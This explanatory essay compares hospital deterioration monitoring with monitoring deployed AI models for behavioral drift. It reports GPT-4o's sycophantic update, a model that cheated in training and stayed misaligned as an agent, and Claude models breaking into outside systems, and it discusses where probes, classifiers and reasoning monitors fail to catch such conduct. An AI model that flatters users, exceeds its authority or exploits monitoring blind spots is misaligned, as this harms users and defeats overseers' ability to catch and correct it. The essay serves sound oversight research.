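# Early warning indicators for misbehavior in deployed AI models, and what hospital deterioration monitoring teaches about them

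## How hospitals watch for deterioration and what the AI counterpart is

An early warning indicator is a measurement that tends to change before a serious failure, early enough for someone to prevent it. Hospitals have used such indicators to monitor ward patients since the 1990s, because patients who collapse on a ward have usually been getting worse for hours. Their breathing quickens or their blood pressure falls, a nurse writes the numbers on the chart, and nobody acts until there is an emergency. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff handle these patients. In nine of those studies, staff called for help late or not at all for 21.4% to 57% of the patients whose records met the written criteria for calling.

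Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. A model that passed its tests at release can become more flattering, or more willing to help with harmful requests, and the evidence may sit in logs and complaints for some time before anyone treats the change as a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to please) even though the company's offline tests had looked good.

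### The ward, the score and the team

On a general ward in the UK, one nurse often looks after six to ten patients, while in intensive care the usual ratio is one to one. Ward nurses take vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, blood oxygen and alertness) at least every four hours for sicker patients and less often for the rest, according to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025). Between measurements, a change in a patient's condition goes unnoticed unless someone happens to look.

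The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), introduced in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 in 2017, combines these routine measurements into one number from 0 to 20 that rises with the risk of serious deterioration. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) requires an urgent review at a score of 5 or 6, usually by a ward doctor or acute-team nurse, and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills at a score of 7 or more.

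Other hospitals use simpler triggers. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* (Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi, 2010) lists the common ones, including a heart rate below 40 or above 130 beats per minute and a systolic blood pressure under 90. Staff may also call the rapid response team because a patient worries them, even if every number is in range, and many hospitals let relatives call too. The team should reach the bedside within 15 minutes. A nurse or a doctor may lead it, but its members must be able to prescribe drugs, manage an airway and deliver intensive care on the spot. *Emergency critical care* reports that at one Australian hospital, low blood oxygen triggered 41% of calls and low blood pressure triggered 28%. In a Portuguese study, the team stayed for a median of 35 minutes and most often gave intravenous fluid.

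Clinicians call this arrangement a rapid response system and divide its clinical work into two limbs. In the afferent limb, ward staff take measurements, recognize that something is wrong, and call for help. The efferent limb is the team that responds and what it does. An administrative limb supplies resources, and a quality improvement limb reviews the calls afterwards. The division lets a hospital identify where it failed. If a patient's record met the calling criteria before a serious event and nobody called, the afferent limb failed, and a better response team would not have helped.

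### What drift means for a deployed model

A deployed model is an AI model in real use, together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and settings. The definition includes these because changing them alone can change behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a period of complaints about the company's coding agent to changes in settings, context handling and the system prompt, while the underlying model stayed the same.

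Misbehavior is conduct that departs from what the developer or operator has specified and that can cause harm, such as deception, sycophancy or exceeding authority. Behavioral drift is a gradual change in how a deployed model tends to behave. The two overlap only in part, since a model can drift harmlessly or for the better, and it can misbehave from its first day without drifting. Medicine similarly defines deterioration relative to an earlier state. *Patient and family-initiated escalation of care* quotes a definition of a deteriorating patient as one who moves from one clinical state to a worse one, so judging deterioration requires knowing the patient's earlier state.

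Researchers do not yet use the word "drift" consistently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses it to mean a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for differences between repeated runs of the same model. By that definition every model drifts all the time, so drift can't serve as a warning. It is better to treat run-to-run variation as noise that a change must exceed before it counts as real.

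Drift in conduct also differs from loss of accuracy. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's benchmark accuracy can rise while it becomes easier to sway by social pressure. A model can also grow warmer and more sycophantic at the same time. In the Claude Code episode, by contrast, the agent became forgetful and wrote worse code, which is mainly a loss of quality. A team that tracks only task scores will miss drift in conduct.

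*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple measure of changed conduct between consecutive versions of a system:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of requests whose type of outcome changed}}{\text{number of requests tested}}$$

The type of outcome is what a version does with a request, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorizing an action. $D$ is the probability, over the requests the system might receive, that this type changes between versions. A team estimates it by running both versions on the same stored set of requests. If the type changes for 30 requests out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.03. The estimate is the same whether the new version refuses 30 harmful requests that the old one answered or answers 30 that the old one refused, so someone still has to read those 30. $D$ also doesn't count cases where a wrong answer replaces a right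 one, because both count as answering, so *RADE* pairs it with a separate score for correctness.

### Three time scales

During a long session, the model's weights stay fixed and only the accumulated text changes. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real working sessions, nearly all of them software engineering, that ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns. They copied the state of each session at several points and asked the copies the same test questions, called probes, to see whether the answers changed. They then discarded the copies so that the probes wouldn't affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. They ran one session through 23 models, and 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how well they kept to their trained assistant manner. When asked for its favorite programming language, one model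 said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

This drift is hardly misbehavior, but some Anthropic models that drifted further also broke simple output-format instructions more often. In contrast, models continuing the same task made more faithful tool calls after the real session, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the task context the models had kept.

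A model's goals can shift within a session too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed agents in a simulated stock-trading job with orders to maximize profit. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the goal.

Over weeks of use, stored memories and users' habits change what the model receives. Evidence on this is limited. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that memory has this effect broadly.

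A model's behavior can change substantially when it is updated or its settings change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the same programming interface in August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in testing might explain some of the gap. But GPT-4o's results barely changed in the same comparison, so a real change in ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation. The model's behavior improved, but its name stayed the same, and the name would not have alerted users to a change for the worse either.

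*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from what it calls product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier. Providers reserve the right to do this and announce changes, if at all, in documentation they can edit at any time. An outside auditor may therefore not know there is anything to re-test.

### The state of AI monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) surveys how organizations monitor AI systems in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They give the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. They also read 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants'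 statements by theme.

The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of what people get from the system. Security monitoring checks for attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring checks for violations of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring tracks effects on human flourishing.

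Rao and colleagues have no separate category for conduct. They list drift detection under functionality, and they mention sycophancy under human factors and deceptive behavior under security. An organization that divided its staff by these categories could have three teams each monitoring part of the same slow change.

The survey's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all immature. Participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale and whether anyone had recorded a baseline of normal behavior to compare later measurements against. They wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and they did not know how often to measure. Several of their complaints concern the response to a warning, which hospitals call the efferent limb. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If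 anything is found, who can act on it?"

Rao and colleagues drew on testimony from practitioners in mid-2025 and papers up to that June, and did not test any monitoring method. Kaplan's October 2026 review supports them on at least one point. It found that none of the studies that track deployed models from outside stated how small a change it could have detected.

Hospitals' methods for detecting deterioration were also immature for a long time. The first medical emergency team started work in Sydney in 1989. Twenty-one years later, *Identifying the hospitalised patient in crisis* (2010) still reported no consensus on how best to detect deterioration and no clear description of what patient monitoring is. In 2019, Difonzo still called the best frequency for taking vital signs unclear. Immature methods therefore don't prove that early warning for AI models will fail, but they do mean that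 a lack of alerts is not good evidence that a model is behaving well.

### The chain and its conditions

From measurement to result, the hospital system forms a chain of seven links, and each has a plausible counterpart for a deployed model.

| Link | On the ward | For a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure | Answers to probes, records of tool use, user complaints |
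| Score | NEWS2 | One number computed from several signals |
| Change over time | The patient's earlier scores | The model's own baseline |
| Threshold | 5 for an urgent review, 7 for an emergency one | A deviation that obliges someone to look |
| Human response | A nurse reads the score and decides to call | A reviewer reads the alert and investigates |
| Escalation | The response team comes to the bedside | Someone with authority restricts the model or rolls it back |
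| Outcome | Fewer cardiac arrests and deaths | Less harm to users and others |

The chain can work only if a detectable phase precedes the harm, a signal changes during that phase, the warning comes early enough to act on, and the response does some good.

Ward patients often show warning signs before they deteriorate, though how often is uncertain. Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi write that such signs precede almost all critical events, by six to eight hours on average. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite a figure of 59% for deteriorations that come with abnormal vital signs, and they note that heart patients can worsen abruptly without any. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers disagree on how abnormal a reading must be to count. It is less certain that AI models show warning signs before they cause harm. Ding and colleagues found that drift was often present at the earliest point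 they measured and then persisted, rather than building up over the session. Updates also change a model abruptly. Monitoring could still give warning after an abrupt change if the harm accumulates gradually, as it might when someone consults a flattering chatbot for weeks. If the harm is a single act, such as deleting a database, there may be no warning signs to detect.

Kaplan's main experiment shows how a signal can stay flat while the thing it should track changes. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. In a Llama model, answers and internal readings shifted together as the share rose. In a Qwen model that reasons before it answers, the internal readings climbed steadily, but the answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice up to a harmful share of three-quarters, and the change became visible only at 90%.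 With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen model's answers shifted at the lower shares too. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so it is unclear how often ordinary updates cause it. But operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a model tested only with reasoning on could pass and then misbehave in use.

Lead time depends on how often anyone measures. Suppose a patient's signs begin six hours before collapse and persist. With rounds every four hours, at least one round falls inside that window and leaves staff at least two hours to respond. With rounds every twelve hours, the longest interval that UK guidance allows, half of such patients would collapse before the next round. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* puts the onset of signs anywhere from eight hours to minutes before collapse. The same arithmetic applies to probes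 of AI models. Tests two months apart, like those of ChatGPT-5, can establish that a model changed, but they cannot warn of any harm it does between tests.

The Royal College of Physicians built NEWS on the premise that early detection, a prompt response and the responders' competence together determine the patient's outcome. Researchers still dispute whether response teams reduce deaths. Developers have some quick remedies that doctors lack, such as restoring an earlier version of a model. Within a session, Ding and colleagues restored the assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style of answer. Their placebo controls suggest that other interruptions might have had much the same effect. Replacing the model mid-task is less sure to work, because the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift*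 picked up their predecessor's drift from the context it left behind.

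## Why gradual deterioration is missed

Most patients whose hearts stop on a hospital ward die. Vincent, Hartman and colleagues (2006) put survival to discharge at around 15% historically, with some later studies closer to 30%. Hospitals can do more than resuscitate faster if arrests come with warning, and in 1990 Schein and colleagues reported that most did. They studied 64 patients who had arrested on general medical wards, and in 84% of cases staff had documented a deterioration in the eight hours before the arrest.

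*Respiratory Rate Predicts Cardiopulmonary Arrest for Internal Medicine Inpatients* (Fieselmann, Hendryx and colleagues, 1993) describes these 64 patients. Thirty-four had complained about their breathing, and 18 had abnormal breathing. Most had an underlying disease that doctors did not expect to kill them quickly, so preventing the arrest might have let them live much longer.

### How often arrests give warning

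*Developing strategies to prevent inhospital cardiac arrest* (Franklin and Mathew, 1994) followed a 1,000-bed public hospital for 20 months. Among 21,505 medical admissions there were 150 cardiac arrests on the wards, and 91% of the patients who had one died. In 99 cases, a nurse or doctor had documented a deterioration in the six hours before the arrest. The failures included nurses not telling a doctor that a patient had become confused or drowsy, doctors not ordering a blood gas test for a patient struggling to breathe or misreading the result, and intensive care doctors not stabilizing patients before moving them.

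*A comparison of antecedents to cardiac arrests* (2004), usually called the ACADEMIA study, was the largest early survey, covering 90 hospitals in the UK, Australia and New Zealand over three consecutive days. It counted 638 events: 308 deaths, 141 cardiac arrests and 189 unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff had documented serious abnormalities before 383 of these events, or 60%. Those patients had 1,032 recorded abnormalities, nearly three each, most often low blood pressure or a fall in consciousness. The study included only abnormalities that staff had written down, so 60% may be too low.

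*The prevalence and significance of abnormal vital signs* examined 7,851 ward patients who had a cardiac arrest. One to four hours before the arrest, 59.4% had at least one abnormal vital sign, but only 13.4% had a severely abnormal one.

Two studies from hospitals with modern monitoring found less warning before cardiac arrests. *Modified Early Warning Score Changes Prior to Cardiac Arrest in General Wards* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2015) calculated an older early warning score for 380 patients in Seoul who had an arrest. For 45.3% of them, even the highest score in the last eight hours before the arrest was in the low-risk range, and the score had risen over the last day in fewer than half. For *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Gonem, Draicchio and colleagues, 2024), three doctors reviewed the observations before 374 arrests in Nottingham. They judged that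 126 patients (33.7%) had needed an urgent assessment in the preceding 24 hours, while the other arrests came suddenly.

The drop from 84% to 34% probably doesn't mean that patients now give less warning. Gonem and colleagues used a stricter test than Schein's group. They counted an abnormality only if a doctor would have wanted an urgent assessment, and they ignored anything in the last 15 minutes before the arrest. Selection also matters, because both the Seoul and the Nottingham hospital had teams that watched electronic records around the clock. When such a team treats a deteriorating patient in time to prevent an arrest, the patient never enters the study, so the remaining arrests are disproportionately sudden. Neither study can establish how large this effect is. The same effect would make a developer's remaining AI incidents look more sudden as the developer got better at catching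 slow changes.

Most of the studies also make warning signs look more useful than they are, because they examined only patients who came to harm and so don't show how many others had the same signs and recovered. Fieselmann and colleagues, however, compared 59 patients who had a cardiopulmonary arrest with 91 from the same units who did not. Over three days, 54% of the arrest patients had at least one breathing rate above 27 per minute, compared with 17% of the others. Pulse and blood pressure did not generally distinguish the groups.

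The high breathing rates also came early. Of the 32 arrest patients who had one, 20 had it on the first of the three days, and only two had a first high reading that was also the last one before the arrest. But these patients had been in hospital for at least three days. Among 15 others whose arrests came sooner, only a third had breathed that fast. So some patients show warning signs days before an arrest, some show them hours before, and a substantial number show none that anyone has found.

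### Skipped measurements

Even when a patient gives warning, the afferent limb can fail at any of three stages. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016), in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, call them detection, recording and action. A nurse may never take the measurement, or may take it without anyone recording the number or seeing what it means. Staff may also understand the number and still not call for help.

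Nurses skip breathing rate more often than any other measurement. *Respiratory rate* (Cretikos, Bellomo and colleagues, 2008) calls it "the neglected vital sign" because hospitals often fail to record it even though it predicts serious events. In one Australian hospital that Difonzo reviews, nurses recorded blood pressure five times a day and breathing rate once. In another study there, researchers observed 441 encounters between nurses and patients. Nurses took some vital signs in about half of the encounters, but they took the basic set of five in only 21% of that half, and in 6% on one surgical ward.

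Nurses said they skipped measurements because of missing equipment, heavy workloads, competing demands from colleagues, and patients who refused. During busy periods and at night, nurses in a Danish hospital measured patients less often than the rules required. Some nurses did not know why breathing rate matters. Others thought that measuring a stable patient was a waste of time. This is a harder problem, because their belief that the patient is stable may depend on old measurements.

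Night staffing may be one reason deterioration is missed, but the evidence is mixed. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a study in which wards without continuous monitoring made 62% of their team calls by day and 38% by night. In intensive care, where patients are monitored continuously, the split was nearly even. They also report that cardiac arrests become more frequent at night as calls become rarer. But an Australian study that directly measured afferent limb failure found it equally common by day and by night.

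### Numbers that nobody reads

A measurement helps only if someone records it and understands it. In a Dutch hospital covered by Difonzo's review, researchers checked 477 sets of vital signs from the two days before 49 patients were rushed to intensive care, and found that 207 sets added up to a critical score. The ward nurses had calculated the score correctly for six of the 477. On a British ward, staff got the National Early Warning Score wrong for 18.9% of patients, and mistakes were more common when the score was high, which means among the sickest patients. This may be partly because high scores require more adding up.

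Information also gets lost between people. A Canadian study looked at the messages nurses and doctors exchanged about 236 patients before a transfer to intensive care. For 39% of the patients, someone had sent a message describing signs that met the calling criteria. Fewer than half of those messages gave two or more vital signs, so a doctor might have learned that a patient's blood pressure was low but not that the patient was also breathing fast.

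Computers can fix much of this. In Nottingham, where software calculates the score, 94.9% of the sets of observations in the day before an arrest were complete. But better measurement did not prevent afferent limb failure in a Finnish hospital that Difonzo describes. Wards with automated monitors recorded a breathing rate for 75% of patients before a team call, against 17% on ordinary wards, but afferent limb failure was more common on the wards with monitors, at 81% against 53%.

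Staff may have relied on the machine to watch patients. Another explanation is that researchers can count a failure only when the record contains a reading that met the criteria. A ward that rarely takes measurements will have fewer such readings than one that measures constantly, so it can report a lower failure rate even though its staff know less about their patients. Similarly, a company that runs few tests of its model's behavior will have few ignored warnings on file because it records few warnings of any kind.

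### Why staff do not call

Failures at the last stage are the easiest to count because the abnormal reading and the call both have a recorded time. The table gives results from seven studies. The Portuguese figure comes from *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016), and the others come from Difonzo's review.

| Setting | What counted as a late call | Share late |
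|---|---|---|
| 23 Australian hospitals, 3,135 calls | More than 15 minutes after the criteria were met | 30.2% |
| Portugal, one hospital, 285 calls | More than 15 minutes | 22.1% |
| Australia, one hospital, 826 calls | 15 minutes or more | 24.6% |
| Brazil, one hospital, 1,148 patients | 30 minutes to 24 hours | 21.4% |
| US, one hospital, 108 calls | More than 30 minutes | 44% |
| Australia, one hospital, 600 reviews | At least 1 hour | 40.3%, then 22% in a later group |
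| US, one hospital, 1,725 patients | 1 hour after the first abnormal vital sign | 57% |

The study with the highest figure used the loosest starting point, because it started timing at the first abnormal sign. The hospital with two figures had run its team for five more years when the second was measured, so practice seems to help.

These studies include only patients for whom someone eventually called a response team. Using data from MERIT, a large Australian trial of response teams, Sundararajan and colleagues report that patients' records had met the calling criteria for more than 15 minutes without a call before 30% of cardiac arrests, 51% of unplanned admissions to intensive care and 50% of unexpected deaths.

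In the Portuguese study, Barbosa and colleagues started with 478 calls over two and a half years but excluded 116 because the forms were incomplete. Poor record-keeping is itself a form of afferent limb failure, so the study's figure of 22.1% could well be an underestimate. Of the 63 late calls, 39.7% were for an abnormal heart rate or low blood pressure, compared with 22.5% of the prompt ones. Staff were quicker to call about abnormal breathing rates and changes in consciousness. The hospital had run its team since 1998, so inexperience with the system is an unlikely cause. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that budget cuts to training, new staff and fear of making an unnecessary call may have contributed, but did not test these explanations.

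Difonzo covers a study of four Australian hospitals in which investigators found 23 unstable patients among 570 and interviewed the staff involved in missed calls. Most had recognized that the patient met the criteria, and three-quarters said they were quite or very concerned. The most common reason for not calling, given by 51.8%, was that they thought they had the situation under control on the ward. Another 14% relied on their own experience with deteriorating patients. More training in recognizing deterioration would have done little for these staff, because they had already recognized it.

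Hierarchy causes further delay. In surveys, 72% of Australian nurses and 76% of Canadian nurses said they would call the patient's own doctor before the emergency team, and 15% of the Canadian nurses were reluctant to call the team for fear of criticism. Going through the doctor adds a step, and the doctor may be slower than the nurse to call the team. In the Brazilian hospital, 29.2% of doctors' calls came late, compared with 17.6% of nurses' calls.

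Staff can also get used to abnormal values. The evidence for this is less direct, because none of these studies measured it. But the Australian nurses named underestimating abnormal signs as an obstacle to calling, and the conditions for habituation are present. In the study by Fieselmann and colleagues, 18 of the 20 patients who breathed too fast on the first day did so again later. A nurse who arrives on the third day sees a rate much like the previous day's. That hospital's rules required a second check only above 30 breaths per minute, so a patient could breathe at 29 for three days without anyone having to recheck the rate.

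Late calls are often associated with higher mortality. In the Brazilian study, 61.8% of patients with late calls died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of the rest. In Portugal, the difference in hospital deaths was small (54.0% compared with 50.5%) and could easily be due to chance. Some of the excess deaths are probably among patients near the end of life, for whom staff hesitate to call an emergency team. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the size of this effect unresolved.

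Patients can still be missed when software handles the recording and the arithmetic. In Nottingham, 24 of the 126 patients who needed an urgent assessment never got one. The score had reached its trigger in 17 of those cases. In the other seven it had not, and Gonem and colleagues suspect that the score sometimes falsely reassured staff.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes failures at both ends of this chain. By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in under a year. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score highly.

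The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

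Before launch, the update went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored test questions, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Staff who knew the company's behavior guidelines also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

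OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. This was like a hospital not measuring one of a patient's vital signs. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A more flattering model would probably score better on such a test, so a good result could not rule out sycophancy and may have been a symptom of it.

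The testers' unease, however, did reach the people who decided whether to launch. OpenAI says it considered holding the update back on the strength of these comments alone, but launched it because users had responded well. This failure came at the last stage, like that of the Australian ward staff who saw the signs but believed that things were under control. OpenAI's testers could only advise, whereas a worried nurse in a hospital could have called the response team even if the patient's vital signs were normal.

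After launch the company moved quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24:** the rollout began. OpenAI completed it on Friday.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
- **Late Sunday, April 27:** OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

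So the company recognized the problem within about three days of starting the rollout. Some of the evidence came from users who had already received the new model.

OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that it will treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. How well that policy would work depends on how often testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI does not report. The early cardiac arrest studies had the same gap. OpenAI ignored a good signal if testers rarely say that an update feels slightly off, but if they say it about most updates, their comments on this one were weak evidence of a problem, and letting them block launches would stop many harmless updates.

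The comparison with a ward patient is weak in one important respect, because GPT-4o's behavior changed abruptly when OpenAI updated it. There was no gradual decline like the hours in which a patient's breathing quickens, so the best opportunity to catch the problem was before the update reached users. OpenAI also knew exactly what it had changed and could undo it.

### Claude Code's decline

The problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looked more gradual from the outside. Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026 traces about six weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

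| Change | In effect (2026) | Intended benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept clearing it, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt told the model to keep its text short | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Worse code |

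The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. The third came six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. Each affected a different share of users, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, although each had begun on a particular day.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. This was a failure to interpret information that had already arrived. Suppose a bug affects one session in twenty and doubles the rate of complaints in those sessions. Complaints overall then rise by only 5%, which would be hard to notice in feedback that goes up and down anyway.

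The three changes also failed in different ways. With the first, Anthropic was slow to act on a known sign, as happens in many late calls for help on a hospital ward. Its own tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster, and the company judged this a good trade for most tasks. When users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision after more feedback, 34 days after making the change.

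The second change introduced a bug that Anthropic's measurements failed to catch. The software should have discarded old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it did so on every later turn. The agent therefore kept working while losing its record of the reasons for its actions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the root cause.

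The third change also passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately. Anthropic could have run a suitable test before the launch but did not. This fault lasted four days, compared with 34 for the first, probably because people were by then looking for faults.

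Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. User reports may not work as well for catching misbehavior. The Claude Code episode was a loss of quality, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent deceived anyone or exceeded its authority. Programmers notice bad code because it slows them down, and they complain, but the first users of the sycophantic GPT-4o gave it good ratings. Complaints are likely to be a much weaker signal for misbehavior that people enjoy, and weaker still for misbehavior they cannot see.

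Anthropic's problems, like OpenAI's, resulted from its own decisions, and several of its remedies reflect this. More of its staff will use the exact version that the public has. It will run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt and, after a waiting period, gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. These measures should help when a fault begins with a change the developer made, because the developer can look for the cause among its recent changes. They offer less protection against drift that builds up in a long session or through a user's stored memories, because the developer may have changed nothing.

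## Which signals change before serious harm

Catching drift that no recent change explains requires measuring it. Hospital experience suggests that the measurement must be easy to take often, give the same reading when nothing has changed, have a known normal range, and shift before the patient collapses.

Breathing rate meets most of these requirements. A nurse can measure it with a watch in one full minute, and the normal adult range is 12 to 20 breaths per minute, according to *An Evaluation of Agreement of Breathing Rates Measured by a Novel Device*. It also changes early. *Clinical evaluation of a wearable sensor for mobile monitoring of respiratory rate* cites a study of 440 ward patients in which breathing rate predicted cardiac arrest better than heart rate, systolic blood pressure or temperature did. In the systematic review *Predicting Cardiopulmonary Arrest with Digital Biomarkers*,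 all four studies of breathing rate found it relevant, and three reported a significant difference between patients who arrested and those who did not.

Staff often count breaths inaccurately. Respiratory rate also rises for many reasons, including pain, dehydration, sepsis and shock, according to *Contact-Based Methods for Measuring Respiratory Rate*. A high rate therefore suggests that something is wrong without identifying it, and a patient with a normal rate may still be in danger. *Temporal patterns of respiratory rate exposure and mortality in critically ill patients* reports that the cutoff of 27 breaths per minute that Fieselmann and colleagues tested has a sensitivity of 0.54 (the share of arrests it catches) and a specificity of 0.83 (the share of other patients it correctly does not flag).

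### Why blood pressure can look normal

Blood pressure is often a late sign because the body defends it. To a rough approximation,

$$\text{blood pressure} = \text{heart rate} \times \text{stroke volume} \times \text{vascular resistance}$$

where stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat and vascular resistance depends on how tight the blood vessels are. Suppose bleeding cuts the stroke volume from 70 to 50 milliliters. If the heart speeds up from 70 to 98 beats per minute, it still pumps 4.9 liters per minute, and the pressure need not change. The vessels can tighten as well. Meanwhile, tissues that are short of oxygen produce acid, and the patient breathes faster to offset it by clearing carbon dioxide.

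Doctors call this compensation. A nurse who checks only blood pressure sees a normal reading, and even a pulse of 98 is far below 130, the common threshold for calling the rapid response team. Blood pressure falls when the heart and vessels can no longer compensate, and by then little time may remain. Consciousness also tends to decline late. *Clinical Sign-Based Rapid Response Team Call Criteria for Identifying Patients*, from a Japanese hospital, infers that staff often called the team before consciousness declined because breathing and circulation failed first.

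Patients follow this sequence less neatly than textbooks suggest. Pulse was a poor guide in the Fieselmann study, perhaps because fear, fever and pain also raise it and some heart drugs keep it low. But *The Importance of Respiratory Rate Monitoring* confirms that breathing rate rises hours before an arrest. The lesson is to measure both the outcome and the effort that keeps it normal.

### Candidate signals for AI models

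Developers have at least five kinds of signal to choose from, and they differ most in who can obtain them and what they miss.

| Signal | Measurement | Who can obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Answers to the same questions before and after a change | Anyone who can query the model | Traits outside the questions; a model that behaves differently in tests |
| Classifiers on real conversations | Share of messages or actions that a second model flags | The provider, or an operator who keeps logs | Harm that resembles permitted work |
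| Internal activations | Movement along directions linked to traits | The developer, or anyone who has the weights | Whether a change is harmful, unless there is a harmless one to compare |
| Written reasoning | What the model writes before it answers or acts | Whoever can see the reasoning, often only the provider | Motives the model does not write down; mistaken reasoning that persuades the reader |
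| User complaints | Number and content of reports | Mainly the provider | Misbehavior that users enjoy or cannot see |

Fixed probes come closest to a routine vital sign, since a few hundred answers are enough to check a model. Their main weakness is coverage. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training and become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat questions made its chat answers look fine, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a set of chat probes would have missed the problem. *Machine Psychometrics* suggests also checking the statistics of ordinary output, since word frequencies may differ between invented and well-grounded text.

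Classifiers run on real use, which probes leave out. Anthropic tested several on transcripts of security exercises in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. One classifier, which ships with Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident and 55% in another, but only 7% in a third. Anthropic thinks the third run looked unusually like a normal security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Tracking the flag rate over weeks might reveal drift, although the rate also changes when users' requests change.

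User complaints are easy to collect and can cover situations that no tester imagined. But they can be slow to reveal a problem, as in the GPT-4o and Claude Code episodes, and sometimes they don't reveal it at all. For example, one of the break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August by searching its own transcripts.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues named such directions persona vectors and used them to monitor changes in a model's character during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven traits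 together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

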